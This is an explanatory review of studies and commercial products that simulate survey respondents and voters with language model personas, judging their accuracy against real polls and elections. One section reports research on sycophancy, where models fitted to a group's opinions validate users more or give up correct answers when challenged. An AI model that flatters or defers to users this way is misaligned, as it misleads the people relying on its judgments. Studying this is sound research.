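In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrongly predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted much more scepticism than people expressed. All three models tested were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, and two were least accurate for Republicans of any group.

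The two named models erred in opposite directions, so a general lean to the left can't fully explain the errors. The groups that models represent least accurately also vary between studies. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over were among those whose opinions models reflected least well. The results for Republicans are therefore a good reason to check that group, but models may misrepresent other groups too.

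The models also avoided the neutral answer on vaccine safety, which 26% of respondents chose. People often choose a neutral option because they have no opinion rather than a moderate one. A model given a profile and a question tends to infer a position from the profile.

Opinion-first generation inherently has this problem because it creates every persona to hold a viewpoint, so the list leaves out people who have never thought about the car ban. If a quarter of residents have no opinion, a synthetic population made from the list will overstate the share of people who support the ban, the share who oppose it, or both, and make the city look more engaged in the argument than it is.

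### Predicting each person and predicting the public

The title of the vaccine paper states that changes to a prompt can make a model better at predicting individual answers but worse at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, which is what a poll measures.

Suppose 60% of residents who match a certain description support the car ban and 40% oppose it, and the model can't distinguish between them. If it predicts support for all of them, it is right about 60% of individuals, but the poll shows unanimous support. If it instead predicts support for a random 60% of them, it gets the shares right but is right about only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of individuals. A researcher who chooses prompts by their accuracy for individuals will therefore favour one that makes the model predict support for everyone, which overstates support by 40 points.

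*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* cites work on Eurobarometer surveys that found the reverse, with some models reproducing overall and subgroup patterns despite limited agreement with individuals. Anyone who wants a synthetic population rather than a set of personal assistants should judge it mainly by the distribution of its answers, both overall and within each group.

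*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its predictions before the human answers existed, so the model could not have seen those answers in training. On 22 questions, simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did. To check how much of the mismatch was due to chance, the researchers split the human respondents at random into two halves. Ranking the questions by average answer or by spread of answers gave almost the same order in both halves, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.92. Noise in the survey could therefore explain very little of the model's error in ranking the questions.

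### Assuming that the groups don't differ

A synthetic population is useful for comparing groups only if it estimates their opinions more accurately than a method that ignores the differences between them. The simplest such method is to use the overall result of a real poll as the estimate for every group. If 52.5% of residents support the car ban, the estimate is 52.5% for cyclists, car owners and every other group.

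This baseline contains no information about any group, so it should be easy to beat. If 60% of cyclists support the ban, the baseline is wrong by 7.5 points, and a model does better with any estimate between 52.5% and 67.5%. It only has to get the direction of the group's difference from the poll's total right, without doubling the size of that difference. A model that fails this test would have been more accurate if it had simply repeated the poll's total, which is why the result counts so heavily against group personas.

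*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compares a model's predictions of group opinion with survey results. It measures a prediction's accuracy by the number of group members a pollster would have to survey to do equally well, so a prediction worth 11 respondents is as accurate as a survey of 11 people from the group. The table gives results for party groups on 113 questions from recent polls, and for 20 demographic and political groups on 36 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Some rows use the model's prediction alone. Others add the model's predicted difference between the group and everyone to the real overall result.

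| Estimate for a group | Worth, party groups | Worth, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Real overall result for every group | 11 | 36 |
| OLMo 3 7B alone | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 24B alone | 6 | 8 |
| Overall result plus OLMo 3's difference | 6 | 34 |
| Overall result plus Mistral Small's difference | 13 | 28 |
| GPT and Claude models alone | | 21 to 169 |
| Overall result plus their difference | | 93 to 491 |

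Both small models did worse on their own than the assumption that every party group holds the same opinions. This is remarkable because party is the label most closely tied to political opinion in the United States. The baseline is crude. A survey of 11 people has a typical error of about 15 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

The GPT and Claude models did much better on the General Social Survey. Their results ranged from 21, below the baseline of 36, to far above it. Adding their predicted differences to the real total was worth at least 93 respondents. Suppose such a model puts support for the car ban at 70% among cyclists and 60% among everyone, while a real poll finds 52.5% overall. Adding the model's 10-point difference to the poll's total gives 62.5% for cyclists. This is much closer to the true 60% than the model's own 70%, because the model overestimated overall support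 but got the difference roughly right.

The survey data came from 2016 to 2022, so the models may have seen results from it in training. A new question about a particular city would be harder. One could also object that the baseline uses a real poll, which a purely synthetic population does not, so it isn't available to someone with no survey. But someone with even a modest poll can use the baseline, and on this evidence should combine the poll with a strong model rather than rely on a weak model's portraits of each group.

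The model also had trouble with ideology in the preregistered test. In an earlier pilot of *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, it predicted the direction of the ideological difference correctly on only 12 of 32 questions, where random guessing would average 16. Ideology was the only characteristic on which it failed in this way. The result shows that information about ideology gave the model no reliable advantage, but not that the model reversed the positions of left and right. If the two groups barely differed on some of these questions, chance would have decided the direction in the human data.

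### Listing viewpoints before answering

If models answer as the most typical member of a group, making them consider several viewpoints first might help. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, ClaimSim, in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. ClaimSim is closer to opinion-first generation than the methods in the other survey comparisons, although the person is fixed in advance.

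Yu and colleagues took 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. For each of a person's characteristics, such as sex or level of education, a language model wrote five claims in answer to the question and summarised where they agreed and conflicted. It then used all the summaries to answer as that person. They compared this method with asking the model for the answer directly and with asking it to reason step by step.

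ClaimSim spread the answers over more of the options but did not reliably make them more accurate. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the real answers (lower is better) when the model answered directly and when it used ClaimSim.

| Model | Gender, direct | Gender, ClaimSim | Politics, direct | Politics, ClaimSim | Religion, direct | Religion, ClaimSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
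| Qwen 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues write that ClaimSim came closer to the real distribution "in most cases". It did so in five of nine cases, and in the other four it was further away than both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. The method changed the generated opinions but did not bring them closer to the public's on average. Its average distance over all nine cases is 0.59, compared with 0.57 for direct answers and 0.55 for step-by-step reasoning.

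ClaimSim did no better at predicting individuals. On gender and politics, it chose a person's exact answer 29 to 41% of the time and never beat the better of the two alternatives. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on gender fell from 40 to 30%. The differences were smaller when the researchers counted only whether the model agreed or disagreed, which suggests that ClaimSim often changed "strongly disagree" to "disagree" without changing sides.

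One failure involved a man born in the 1970s, with a middle level of education, who agreed that university is more important for a boy than for a girl. The claim written for his sex was that boys benefit more from university because of what society expects of them, and the claim written for his education was that both sexes deserve equal support. The model predicted that he would disagree, even though it had been given the first claim, which supported his view.

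For half the questions, the models' claims all took one side, whatever the person's characteristics. For example, when asked whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public places, the models wrote claims in favour for every demographic group. They produced varied claims for all the questions on religion and 60% of those on gender, but for only 15% of those on politics. Yu and colleagues blame preference tuning for the one-sided claims, which is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions from before tuning.

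ClaimSim might also have found more rare viewpoints if it had asked for five different claims in one request, instead of making five separate requests for one claim each. Theory predicts that a model will repeat its most likely answer across separate requests but move on to others in a list. Asking about one characteristic at a time invites stereotypes too, because the model has to give one opinion typical of men in general and another typical of people with little schooling.

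A better list would help only with the missing viewpoints. It would not have improved the prediction for the man who thought university was more important for boys, because his viewpoint was already on the list. The model needs better evidence about him than his sex, education and decade of birth to predict that he holds it.

### Personas built from people's answers

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) replaced demographic descriptions with people's answers to other survey questions. It used OpinionQA, which contains answers from 18,339 people to 1,476 questions, though each person answered only some of them.

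Their method borrows collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. It gives each person and each question a vector of 16 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known answers as closely as possible:

predicted answer = *u*₁*q*₁ + *u*₂*q*₂ + … + *u*₁₆*q*₁₆

Here *u* is the person's vector, *q* is the question's, and an answer is a number from 0 to 1. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers each, a resident with (0.9, 0.2) and a car-ban question with (0.8, 0.5) would give a prediction of 0.72 + 0.10, or 0.82, which is close to full support. A small network then converts the person's vector into an input that steers the language model. The persona has no name, age or job from which the model could infer a stereotype.

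With four small models, the method predicted 60 to 62% of people's answers correctly. The best alternative for each model, which gave it either the person's demographic details or five of their earlier answers, reached 34 to 39%. For people the steering network had never seen, accuracy rose with the number of answers available:

| Answers known per person | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
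| 1 | 39 to 41% |
| 5 | 47 to 49% |
| 20 | 51 to 55% |
| 100 | 53 to 59% |

Li and colleagues also sorted people into six clusters by their opinions. The clusters cut across demographic groups, and some combined views that a persona writer might not put together. In one cluster that leaned Republican, 99% gave top priority to admitting more legal immigrants, and 96% thought that reducing illegal immigration would do a great deal to reduce economic inequality. These percentages are so high partly because the method groups people by their answers, but someone who knew only which party these people leaned toward could miss the combination.

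However, the clusters predicted answers only slightly better than party labels did. Accuracy was 54 to 56% when each person received the average vector of their cluster and 53 to 56% when they received the average vector of their party, a difference of at most 1.4 points. Most of the improvement over ordinary prompts therefore came from training on survey answers, and very little came from replacing parties with clusters of like-minded people.

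The test was also easier than it sounds. Li and colleagues hid some of each person's answers at random, so the system had usually seen other people's answers to the same question. If a thousand residents have answered a question on the car ban, this approach may predict what another resident would say. It wouldn't work in the same way for a question that nobody has answered, because the question's vector comes from people's answers to it.

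*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested that harder task. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the people on other subjects, in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation among people. The twins did only modestly better than the same model without personal information.

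Real answers can instead correct the final estimate. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares real survey data with the distributions of answers that 15 models generated. Adding demographic details to the prompt did not consistently improve the match. Calibrating the models' estimates on real answers improved it by 16.3% on average, but made it worse for some groups.

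In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, training a model on an earlier round of the same survey helped it rank questions by how much they divide people, but the model still underestimated the size of the divisions. A council could use such a model to find out that the car ban is more divisive than longer library hours, but the results would make residents look closer to agreement on both than they are.

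A language model may not be necessary for some of these predictions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with programs that use only the similarity between the texts of survey questions. Without any description of the person, such a program can predict that someone who agreed that the centre has too many cars will probably agree that its traffic is too heavy. The language models did not always do better. The comparison covered a narrow subject area in English, but later studies could easily include a similar test. All three alternatives that Li and colleagues tried used a language model.

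## Trials that train models on the generated data or show it to people

A synthetic population that can't accurately stand in for a poll might still be useful in other ways. An assistant trained on invented people may learn to serve real ones, and readers may benefit from the invented people's arguments even if nobody knows how many real people share them. To test either possibility, researchers have to train a model on the generated text or show it to people, because measures of distance and coverage apply only to the text.

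### Learning someone's tastes from eight choices

Singh and colleagues wanted an assistant that adapts to a new user after seeing only a few of that user's choices (few-shot personalisation). They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on the choices of their 1,500 synthetic users. Each training example contained several pairs of answers, with the user's preferred answer in each pair marked, followed by a new question with two more answers. The model learned to give a higher probability to the answer this user would prefer. Because the users had conflicting tastes, the model had to infer each user's tastes from the choices in the example.

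The users and questions in the test were not in the training data. GPT-4o read a user's full description and chose between an answer from the original Llama and one from an alternative. A win rate of 50% means the alternative was no better than the original.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model, shown the user's earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Preference tuning on everyone's choices pooled | 72.4% |
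| Few-shot personalisation | 82.6% |
| Few-shot personalisation, describing the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the user's full description | 90.9% |

Pooled tuning uses no information about the individual user, yet it won 72.4% of the time. Much of the personalised model's 82.6% win rate may therefore come from answers that GPT-4o would prefer regardless of the user. The personalised model needed eight earlier choices to reach that rate, and with four it won 72.1% of the time, about the same as pooled tuning.

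In the best version, the model uses the user's earlier choices to write a description of the user, then answers the question. Singh and colleagues conclude that this effectively recovers the user's real description, but the example they print is less convincing. The real persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who values long-term financial security and is interested in living in a van. The model described a "nature-loving individual" who cares about sustainability more than possessions, and suggested volunteering at a community garden. Her profile doesn't mention nature or the environment. All three personas that Singh and colleagues printed as evidence of diversity also had environmental interests, so the model may have learned what people in this synthetic population typically like.

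The range of the training population mattered in a simpler task, where users wanted film reviews that were positive or negative, and short or long. The personalised model won 80.4% of the time for the kinds of user in its training data, but only 73.6% for combinations of preferences missing from it. An assistant trained on a synthetic population with no car owners who support the car ban might likewise serve such people less well.

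### The same model with 50 real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose between two answers to each of nine questions. The model used those choices to personalise its answers to 11 new questions, and each person compared these answers with an alternative. People preferred the personalised answer to the original model's answer 68.2% of the time, and to the answer of a model trained to imitate varied answers from the same data 72.3% of the time.

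Real people preferred the output of a model that had learned from invented people, which is better evidence than any similarity score. It is less clear that they preferred it because it was personalised, since the human study had no comparison with pooled tuning, which had won 72.4% of the time with synthetic users. Showing participants some answers personalised for somebody else would have tested this. It would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already prepared answers for every possible set of earlier choices.

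The fall from 82.6% to 68.2% has at least two possible explanations. One is that the synthetic test was partly circular. A model such as GPT-4o had added sentences to each persona until the persona's choices were nearly certain. GPT-4o then judged the answers by reading those sentences, whereas real people have no written list of their preferences to consult. The synthetic score therefore partly measures how well the small model predicts GPT-4o's reading of a description that GPT-4o, or a similar model, helped to write.

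The other explanation is that people often don't care which of two answers they get. Suppose real people chose exactly as the synthetic users did on 56% of the questions and chose at random on the other 44%. The win rate would be 0.56 × 82.6 + 0.44 × 50, or about 68%. The drop alone therefore can't show whether the personas misrepresent people's tastes. Showing participants some pairs twice would measure how consistent their choices are.

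The overall preference is unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and colleagues report a probability below one in 100 million, although their test treats all the choices as independent when each person made 11. But 50 people are too few to show whom the assistant serves badly. Even if they were split evenly, there would be only about ten per continent, so the model could have failed completely for one region without much effect on the total. This is a serious gap because the method is meant to stop models from neglecting minority viewpoints.

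The researchers also made the two answers in each pair similar in length, format and number of viewpoints. This makes the comparison fairer, but an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no such controls.

### Recommendations are easier than disputes

None of these results concerns contested questions, because the data left out questions about values. A typical request was "Can you recommend a good podcast?" Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as who is right in the war between Israel and Hamas.

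Because of this difference, a high win rate could be a sign of harm on a contested question. If the assistant infers from Frank's choices that he likes detective stories and recommends one, a higher win rate means better service. But if it infers that he opposes the car ban and gives him only arguments against it, he may prefer that answer too, and the win rate will rise as he hears less from the other side. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of echo chambers.

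Their one check on disputed topics used PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences between chatbot answers, many of them on politics and values. The personalised method predicted which of two answers a new person had preferred 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled tuning. This large difference suggests that people's earlier choices help predict their later ones on contested questions.

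However, this is weak evidence for training on synthetic users. Singh and colleagues write that they ran the method on PRISM, which suggests that they trained it on real people's choices. The model also only chose between existing answers, and nobody judged new ones. Some of its success might come from predicting preferences about style, since someone who always picks the shorter answer is easy to predict without knowing their opinions.

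### Checking personas with people who play the same parts

An earlier project, *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025), did generate preferences on contested questions. It built 1,586 personas by taking demographic details from US Census Bureau survey records of real people, adding personality scores and values, and having GPT-4 write the rest. It then selected 3,868 PRISM questions that GPT-4 classified as controversial and assigned them to personas at random. This was a sensible precaution against one kind of stereotype, meant to stop a model from linking each topic with the group that asks about it most.

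For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to suit the persona. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would prefer the second answer, and a model playing the persona agreed 96% of the time. This produced 317,200 feedback pairs, 200 for each persona. Because GPT-4 wrote both answers, the preferences reflect GPT-4's predictions of what such people want.

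To check the role-play, the researchers hired 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. Four people played each persona and chose between answers to ten questions, and the researchers compared the majority choice of three of them with the models' choices. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

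If chance agreement is 50%, matching people on eight of ten questions gives a kappa of 0.6, and matching them on nine gives 0.8. GPT-4's scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a single question could move a score from one end of that range to the other. Castricato and colleagues also describe the ranking of the models inconsistently, singling out GPT-4 for its high agreement with people and then writing that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more.

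A larger problem is that the participants weren't giving their own views. A person and a model both asked to play Arthur, the retired bus driver, might agree perfectly because their answers reflect the same stereotype of retired bus drivers. Wang and colleagues found that models speaking as members of a group often resembled outsiders' imitations more than the members themselves. One would therefore expect high agreement between a model and human imitators whether or not the personas are stereotypes.

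The human checks in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) have the same limit. Annotators rate how well a synthetic user's request fits the written profile and whether the more error-prone versions look like something a real user might write. A synthetic user can score high on both ratings without resembling any real person.

PERSONA also tested whether models could tailor answers to a persona, with another model judging the results. Models that didn't see the persona succeeded only about 5% of the time. The best method was to have the model summarise the parts of the persona relevant to the question before answering. These summaries most often left out details such as age and lifestyle. This fits Yao's finding that extra demographic details add little once the occupation is given, and suggests that a long profile may be most useful when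 the model ignores much of it.

### Fitting a model to a group

A model trained to share a group's opinions might also agree too readily with its users, a fault known as sycophancy. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), using four small models and 13 American groups, including Democrats, women and people on low incomes. They used real answers to Pew surveys instead of invented personas, though a model wrote the arguments for each answer.

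In training, the group's most common answer always counted as the preferred one, even when a large minority had chosen another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way therefore represents a group's most common answer and not its range of opinion.

On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. Adding a one-line persona to the prompt raised this only to 30.2%, while direct preference optimisation raised it to 40.6%. The training also widened existing gaps. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and this gap roughly doubled because the match improved more for Democrats.

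Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy in three main ways. They showed the models 200 forum posts by people whom other users had judged in the wrong, and rated how strongly each reply validated the poster, accepted the poster's account and avoided a plain verdict. They asked factual questions in which the user hinted at an answer, sometimes a wrong one. They also challenged the models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

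Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating towards the people who wrote the posts, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less validating. But the models trained on Democrats' answers also gave up fewer correct factual answers when challenged, so the results don't show a general rise in agreement. Averaging these changes into one sycophancy score would hide about half or more of the change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

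Zhao and colleagues note that some of these changes may not be sycophancy. A model that adopts a group's views on what people owe their families will judge a family quarrel differently, without necessarily deferring to the person describing it. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could come from chance in the training.

The study doesn't test whether a model agrees too readily with users from the group it was fitted to. Zhao and colleagues removed every sign of the user's identity from the test questions, so that any change had to come from the training. A personalised assistant would often have that information. To test whether a model fitted to shopkeepers agrees too readily with them, researchers would have to ask it the same question twice, once as Frank the shop owner and once as a user who reveals nothing about who they are.

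### Letting readers watch the personas argue

Personas might also help people understand a dispute, but testing this requires human readers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, built a website on which GPT-4 generates five personas with different backgrounds, who take turns debating a question. For "Should humans colonize space?" the five included an aerospace engineer and a resource economist. Users can edit or replace the personas before each round.

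Shi and colleagues prompt the model for each persona's background first and for an argument only later, because explicitly linking a background to a position risks creating stereotypes. The separation may help, but the model still has to assign a position to a persona such as an aerospace engineer.

The aim was to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Forty people aged 18 to 34, mostly college students, explored four topics with the debate website and four with a search engine that sorts extracts from web pages into arguments for and against. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at text that agreed or disagreed with their view. They also rated their support for each proposal before and after reading, and completed a questionnaire on their general tendency towards confirmation bias.

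An earlier version of the paper reported that the debates worked. Participants in the debates looked at opposing arguments about 16% longer than at ones they agreed with, after adjustment for length, a statistically significant difference. With the search engine, the difference was about 10% and not significant. But a significant result for one system and a non-significant one for the other doesn't show that the systems differ, and 16% and 10% are not far apart.

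The evidence on beliefs had a different flaw. People became less supportive of the proposal in 24.4% of the debate sessions, compared with 11.8% of the search sessions, and the researchers interpreted this as movement away from people's initial positions. But the scale measured support for the proposal, so "less supportive" would also include someone who already opposed colonising space and became more opposed, which is the opposite of overcoming confirmation bias.

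In September 2025, Shi and colleagues replaced the whole analysis and found that the debates did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or shift people away from their prior beliefs. The remaining benefit is a "buffering effect", meaning that the debates gave some protection against bias that comes from a person's own cognitive tendencies. This is a much smaller claim than the original, and anyone who cites the study for a reduction in confirmation bias is relying on the discarded analysis.

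A trial this small can't rule out a useful effect either. In the earlier version's figures, people changed their rating in 37.5% of the 160 debate sessions and 31.9% of the 160 search sessions. Even if the sessions were independent, the true difference could plausibly lie between 5 percentage points in favour of the search engine and 16 in favour of the debates. The sessions took place during a single laboratory visit, so they can't show whether any change lasted.

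The trial did show how people use such a list, which measures of the text could not. In the largest group of sessions, 75 of 156, people ran more rounds of debate but spent less time on each, and chose relatively few personas who opposed the proposal. Some seem to have been learning the basics from supporters before turning to critics. Still, even a complete list won't broaden people's views if they choose personas from only one side. Some participants rewrote personas they thought were biased, and one created a cat to argue about animal testing. Four noticed that later rounds repeated earlier points.

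The closest later trials don't give readers personas to choose from. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a trial in which 4,088 Americans each discussed policy questions with one of six language models. People's beliefs shifted on a wide range of topics, and the six models had very similar effects. The researchers compared these shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with one another. The polls had reduced the gap between the parties, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations with models did. The trial had about 100 times as many participants as the debate study, so it is much stronger evidence that talking to a model can change opinions. It is unknown whether using several opposing personas instead of a single chatbot would reduce polarisation.

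Debate has shown clearer benefits when one side is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI, even when they held strong prior beliefs. Accuracy can't be the goal for a contested question such as the car ban.

Personas don't seem to be good substitutes for the human readers in these trials, although using them would be much cheaper. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave their views on three topics before and after reading comments. On average, the comments moved them slightly towards more balanced positions. The researchers then gave models each participant's profile and the same information, and asked them to predict that person's new position and ranking of the comments.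 The models struggled to reproduce how people changed their minds.

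## Use in election campaigns and market research

Businesses and political campaigns already pay for synthetic voters, focus groups and customer panels. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Key (2026) recounts in *It's kind of like magic* that the finding came from personas run by Aaru, a New York start-up, and that the article didn't mention this at first.

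### What companies sell

Simile, a start-up in California, builds AI stand-ins for real consumers, which it calls agentic twins. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, used 400,000 of the twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

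*AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, describes how Aaru and the British firm Electric Twin simulate respondents. Aaru gives each agent the kind of news that the person it represents would probably follow. Electric Twin starts with a client's data on, for example, 5,000 people and predicts how they would answer another question. For each synthetic respondent, it averages several predictions made with different models and prompts.

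Some of the products are for politics. Aaru advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office", and Prime Radiant is working on a tool for a British mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Older polling firms have also entered the market. YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of synthetic responses, in 2024. It is hard to tell how many campaigns use these products. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that if a campaign is using the technology, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet".

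All these products start with people and then generate their opinions, so the survey evidence on persona-first generation applies to them directly.

### The companies' own evidence

Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy was measured. Aaru has published more detail. In August 2025 the consulting firm EY challenged it to recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors without seeing the results. The survey had taken six months and cost seven figures, and the simulation took a day. Aaru reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.90 over 53 questions, which EY presents as "a median correlation of 90%".

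A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so this result does not mean 90% accuracy. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over three options for the city centre and a simulation gives 90, 6 and 4%, the correlation is a perfect 1 because the order is the same, although the simulation is 40 points too high on the most popular option. If Aaru ranked the answers within each question, which seems the natural reading, the result is good evidence that it can predict which answer will be most popular, but weak evidence that it can predict each answer's share.

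Aaru offers prospective clients a similar test, according to Fortune (2026). The client provides an old survey, and Aaru reruns it without seeing the results. This is fairer than a demonstration Aaru chooses itself. But if the old results or similar ones were published, the model may have been trained on them.

Three days before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's model gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning. On the eve of the vote, it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Silver Bulletin's forecast, based on real polls, had given her a 48.2% chance, and one election can't show which of two forecasts so close to 50% was more accurate.

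Other tests have been more favourable, but most had a sponsor. In a preregistered study paid for by Electric Twin and reported by CMOtech UK, Electric Twin's simulated respondents fell within the same range as real people on most questions. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards, but the difficulty of the test depends on how "range" is defined. If it means the spread of individual answers, a simulated population that always gave the middle answer would pass on any question that divides people.

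The consultancy PyMC Labs and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive compared synthetic shoppers with 9,300 people who had rated product ideas in 57 surveys. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the main result as about 90% of the reliability of a human survey, and notes that the study compared stated intentions, not purchases. I expect personal-care products to be an easier subject than a contested question, since opinions about them depend less on people's values.

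### Results that repeat but are wrong

A company that runs a synthetic panel twice and gets similar answers may wrongly conclude that the panel is accurate. *Consistently Wrong*, a German research centre's summary (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples through Prolific. The combined data had 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

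They generated the synthetic respondents in three ways. The simplest used a single prompt to produce a batch. The iterative method generated respondents one after another. The two-stage method first created a diverse set of personas, then added respondents to that set to form a larger sample. The table shows how often, on average, results passed a check for consistency between waves.

| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
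|---|---|
| Batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| One respondent after another | 0.75 |
| Diverse personas, then expansion | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The two-stage method came closest to people in the consistency of its results, but no method closely matched the human answers. Average agreement with them stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The summary doesn't rank the methods on agreement, but it reports that the more sophisticated ones improved agreement much less than they improved consistency.

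Repetition reveals only the errors that change from one run to the next. If three weekly simulations put support for the car ban at 79, 80 and 81% and real support is 50%, the results are consistent but about 30 points too high. Homogenisation can help a panel pass a repeatability test, because a model that gave every persona the same answer every week would be perfectly repeatable. Human samples differ a little by chance, which is why even they scored only 0.87.

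Results were most stable for demographics and broad preferences, and much less stable for perceptions of products, scales built from several questions, and relationships between variables. This is a problem for market researchers, who often need to know which customers want what and why. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for marketing researchers, warns that language models' answers often lack the variance needed to find such relationships. A better prompt can add some variance, but the researcher chooses it, so it leaves out the surprises a human sample would contain.

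### Fourteen Senate races

The 2026 midterm elections made it possible to test synthetic polls against results that no model could have seen in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. Verasight sells surveys of its own human panel, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic surveys failing.

For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed table of the population, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each side. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with that day's polling averages.

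| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across races. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Removing the lean leaves about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls, so most of the polls' advantage came from leaning less. Matching the personas to the 2024 electorate may have contributed to the lean, though the polls erred in the same direction.

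The polls were more accurate than the simulation, but not by much. Predicting one more winner out of 14 could easily be luck, and the returns were still preliminary. The simulation was also compared with averages of polls, so a campaign choosing between a simulation and one small poll of its own might find a smaller difference.

In Verasight's study, most differences between groups of synthetic voters were in the right direction but too small, whereas Smith found that the differences in the Pew study were exaggerated. The counting method could explain some of this discrepancy, because Verasight used probabilities, which don't turn a group's narrow majority into a unanimous one. Verasight's errors were largest among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the groups a campaign most needs to understand.

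In *Polling Without People*, a university team (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) made a similar attempt to estimate the vote for the House of Representatives, but erred in the opposite direction. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read before asking how they would vote. The personas favoured Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details had been less Democratic, so the extra material moved the estimate towards the polling average and then well past it. Simulated votes in earlier elections had also moved left when models wrote more of each persona.

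This simulation covered a single week and was judged against other polls rather than the election result. Still, one carefully built system leaned too far right in 2026 and another leaned too far left, so a campaign can't correct a synthetic poll by subtracting a standard amount.

### Mixing synthetic and real respondents

Some pollsters add synthetic respondents to real ones. The Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a sample of 373 people with 114 AI agents, making the agents 23% of the total. If the agents' answers were off by 12 points, they would shift the result by almost 3 points, while the larger sample would make the result look more precise. Even Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, has a low opinion of this approach.

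There is a better way to combine them. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, who told Key that it is "kind of like magic", was referring to an established statistical framework. In its simplest form, a model predicts answers for the whole population and for the people surveyed, and the real answers correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people surveyed

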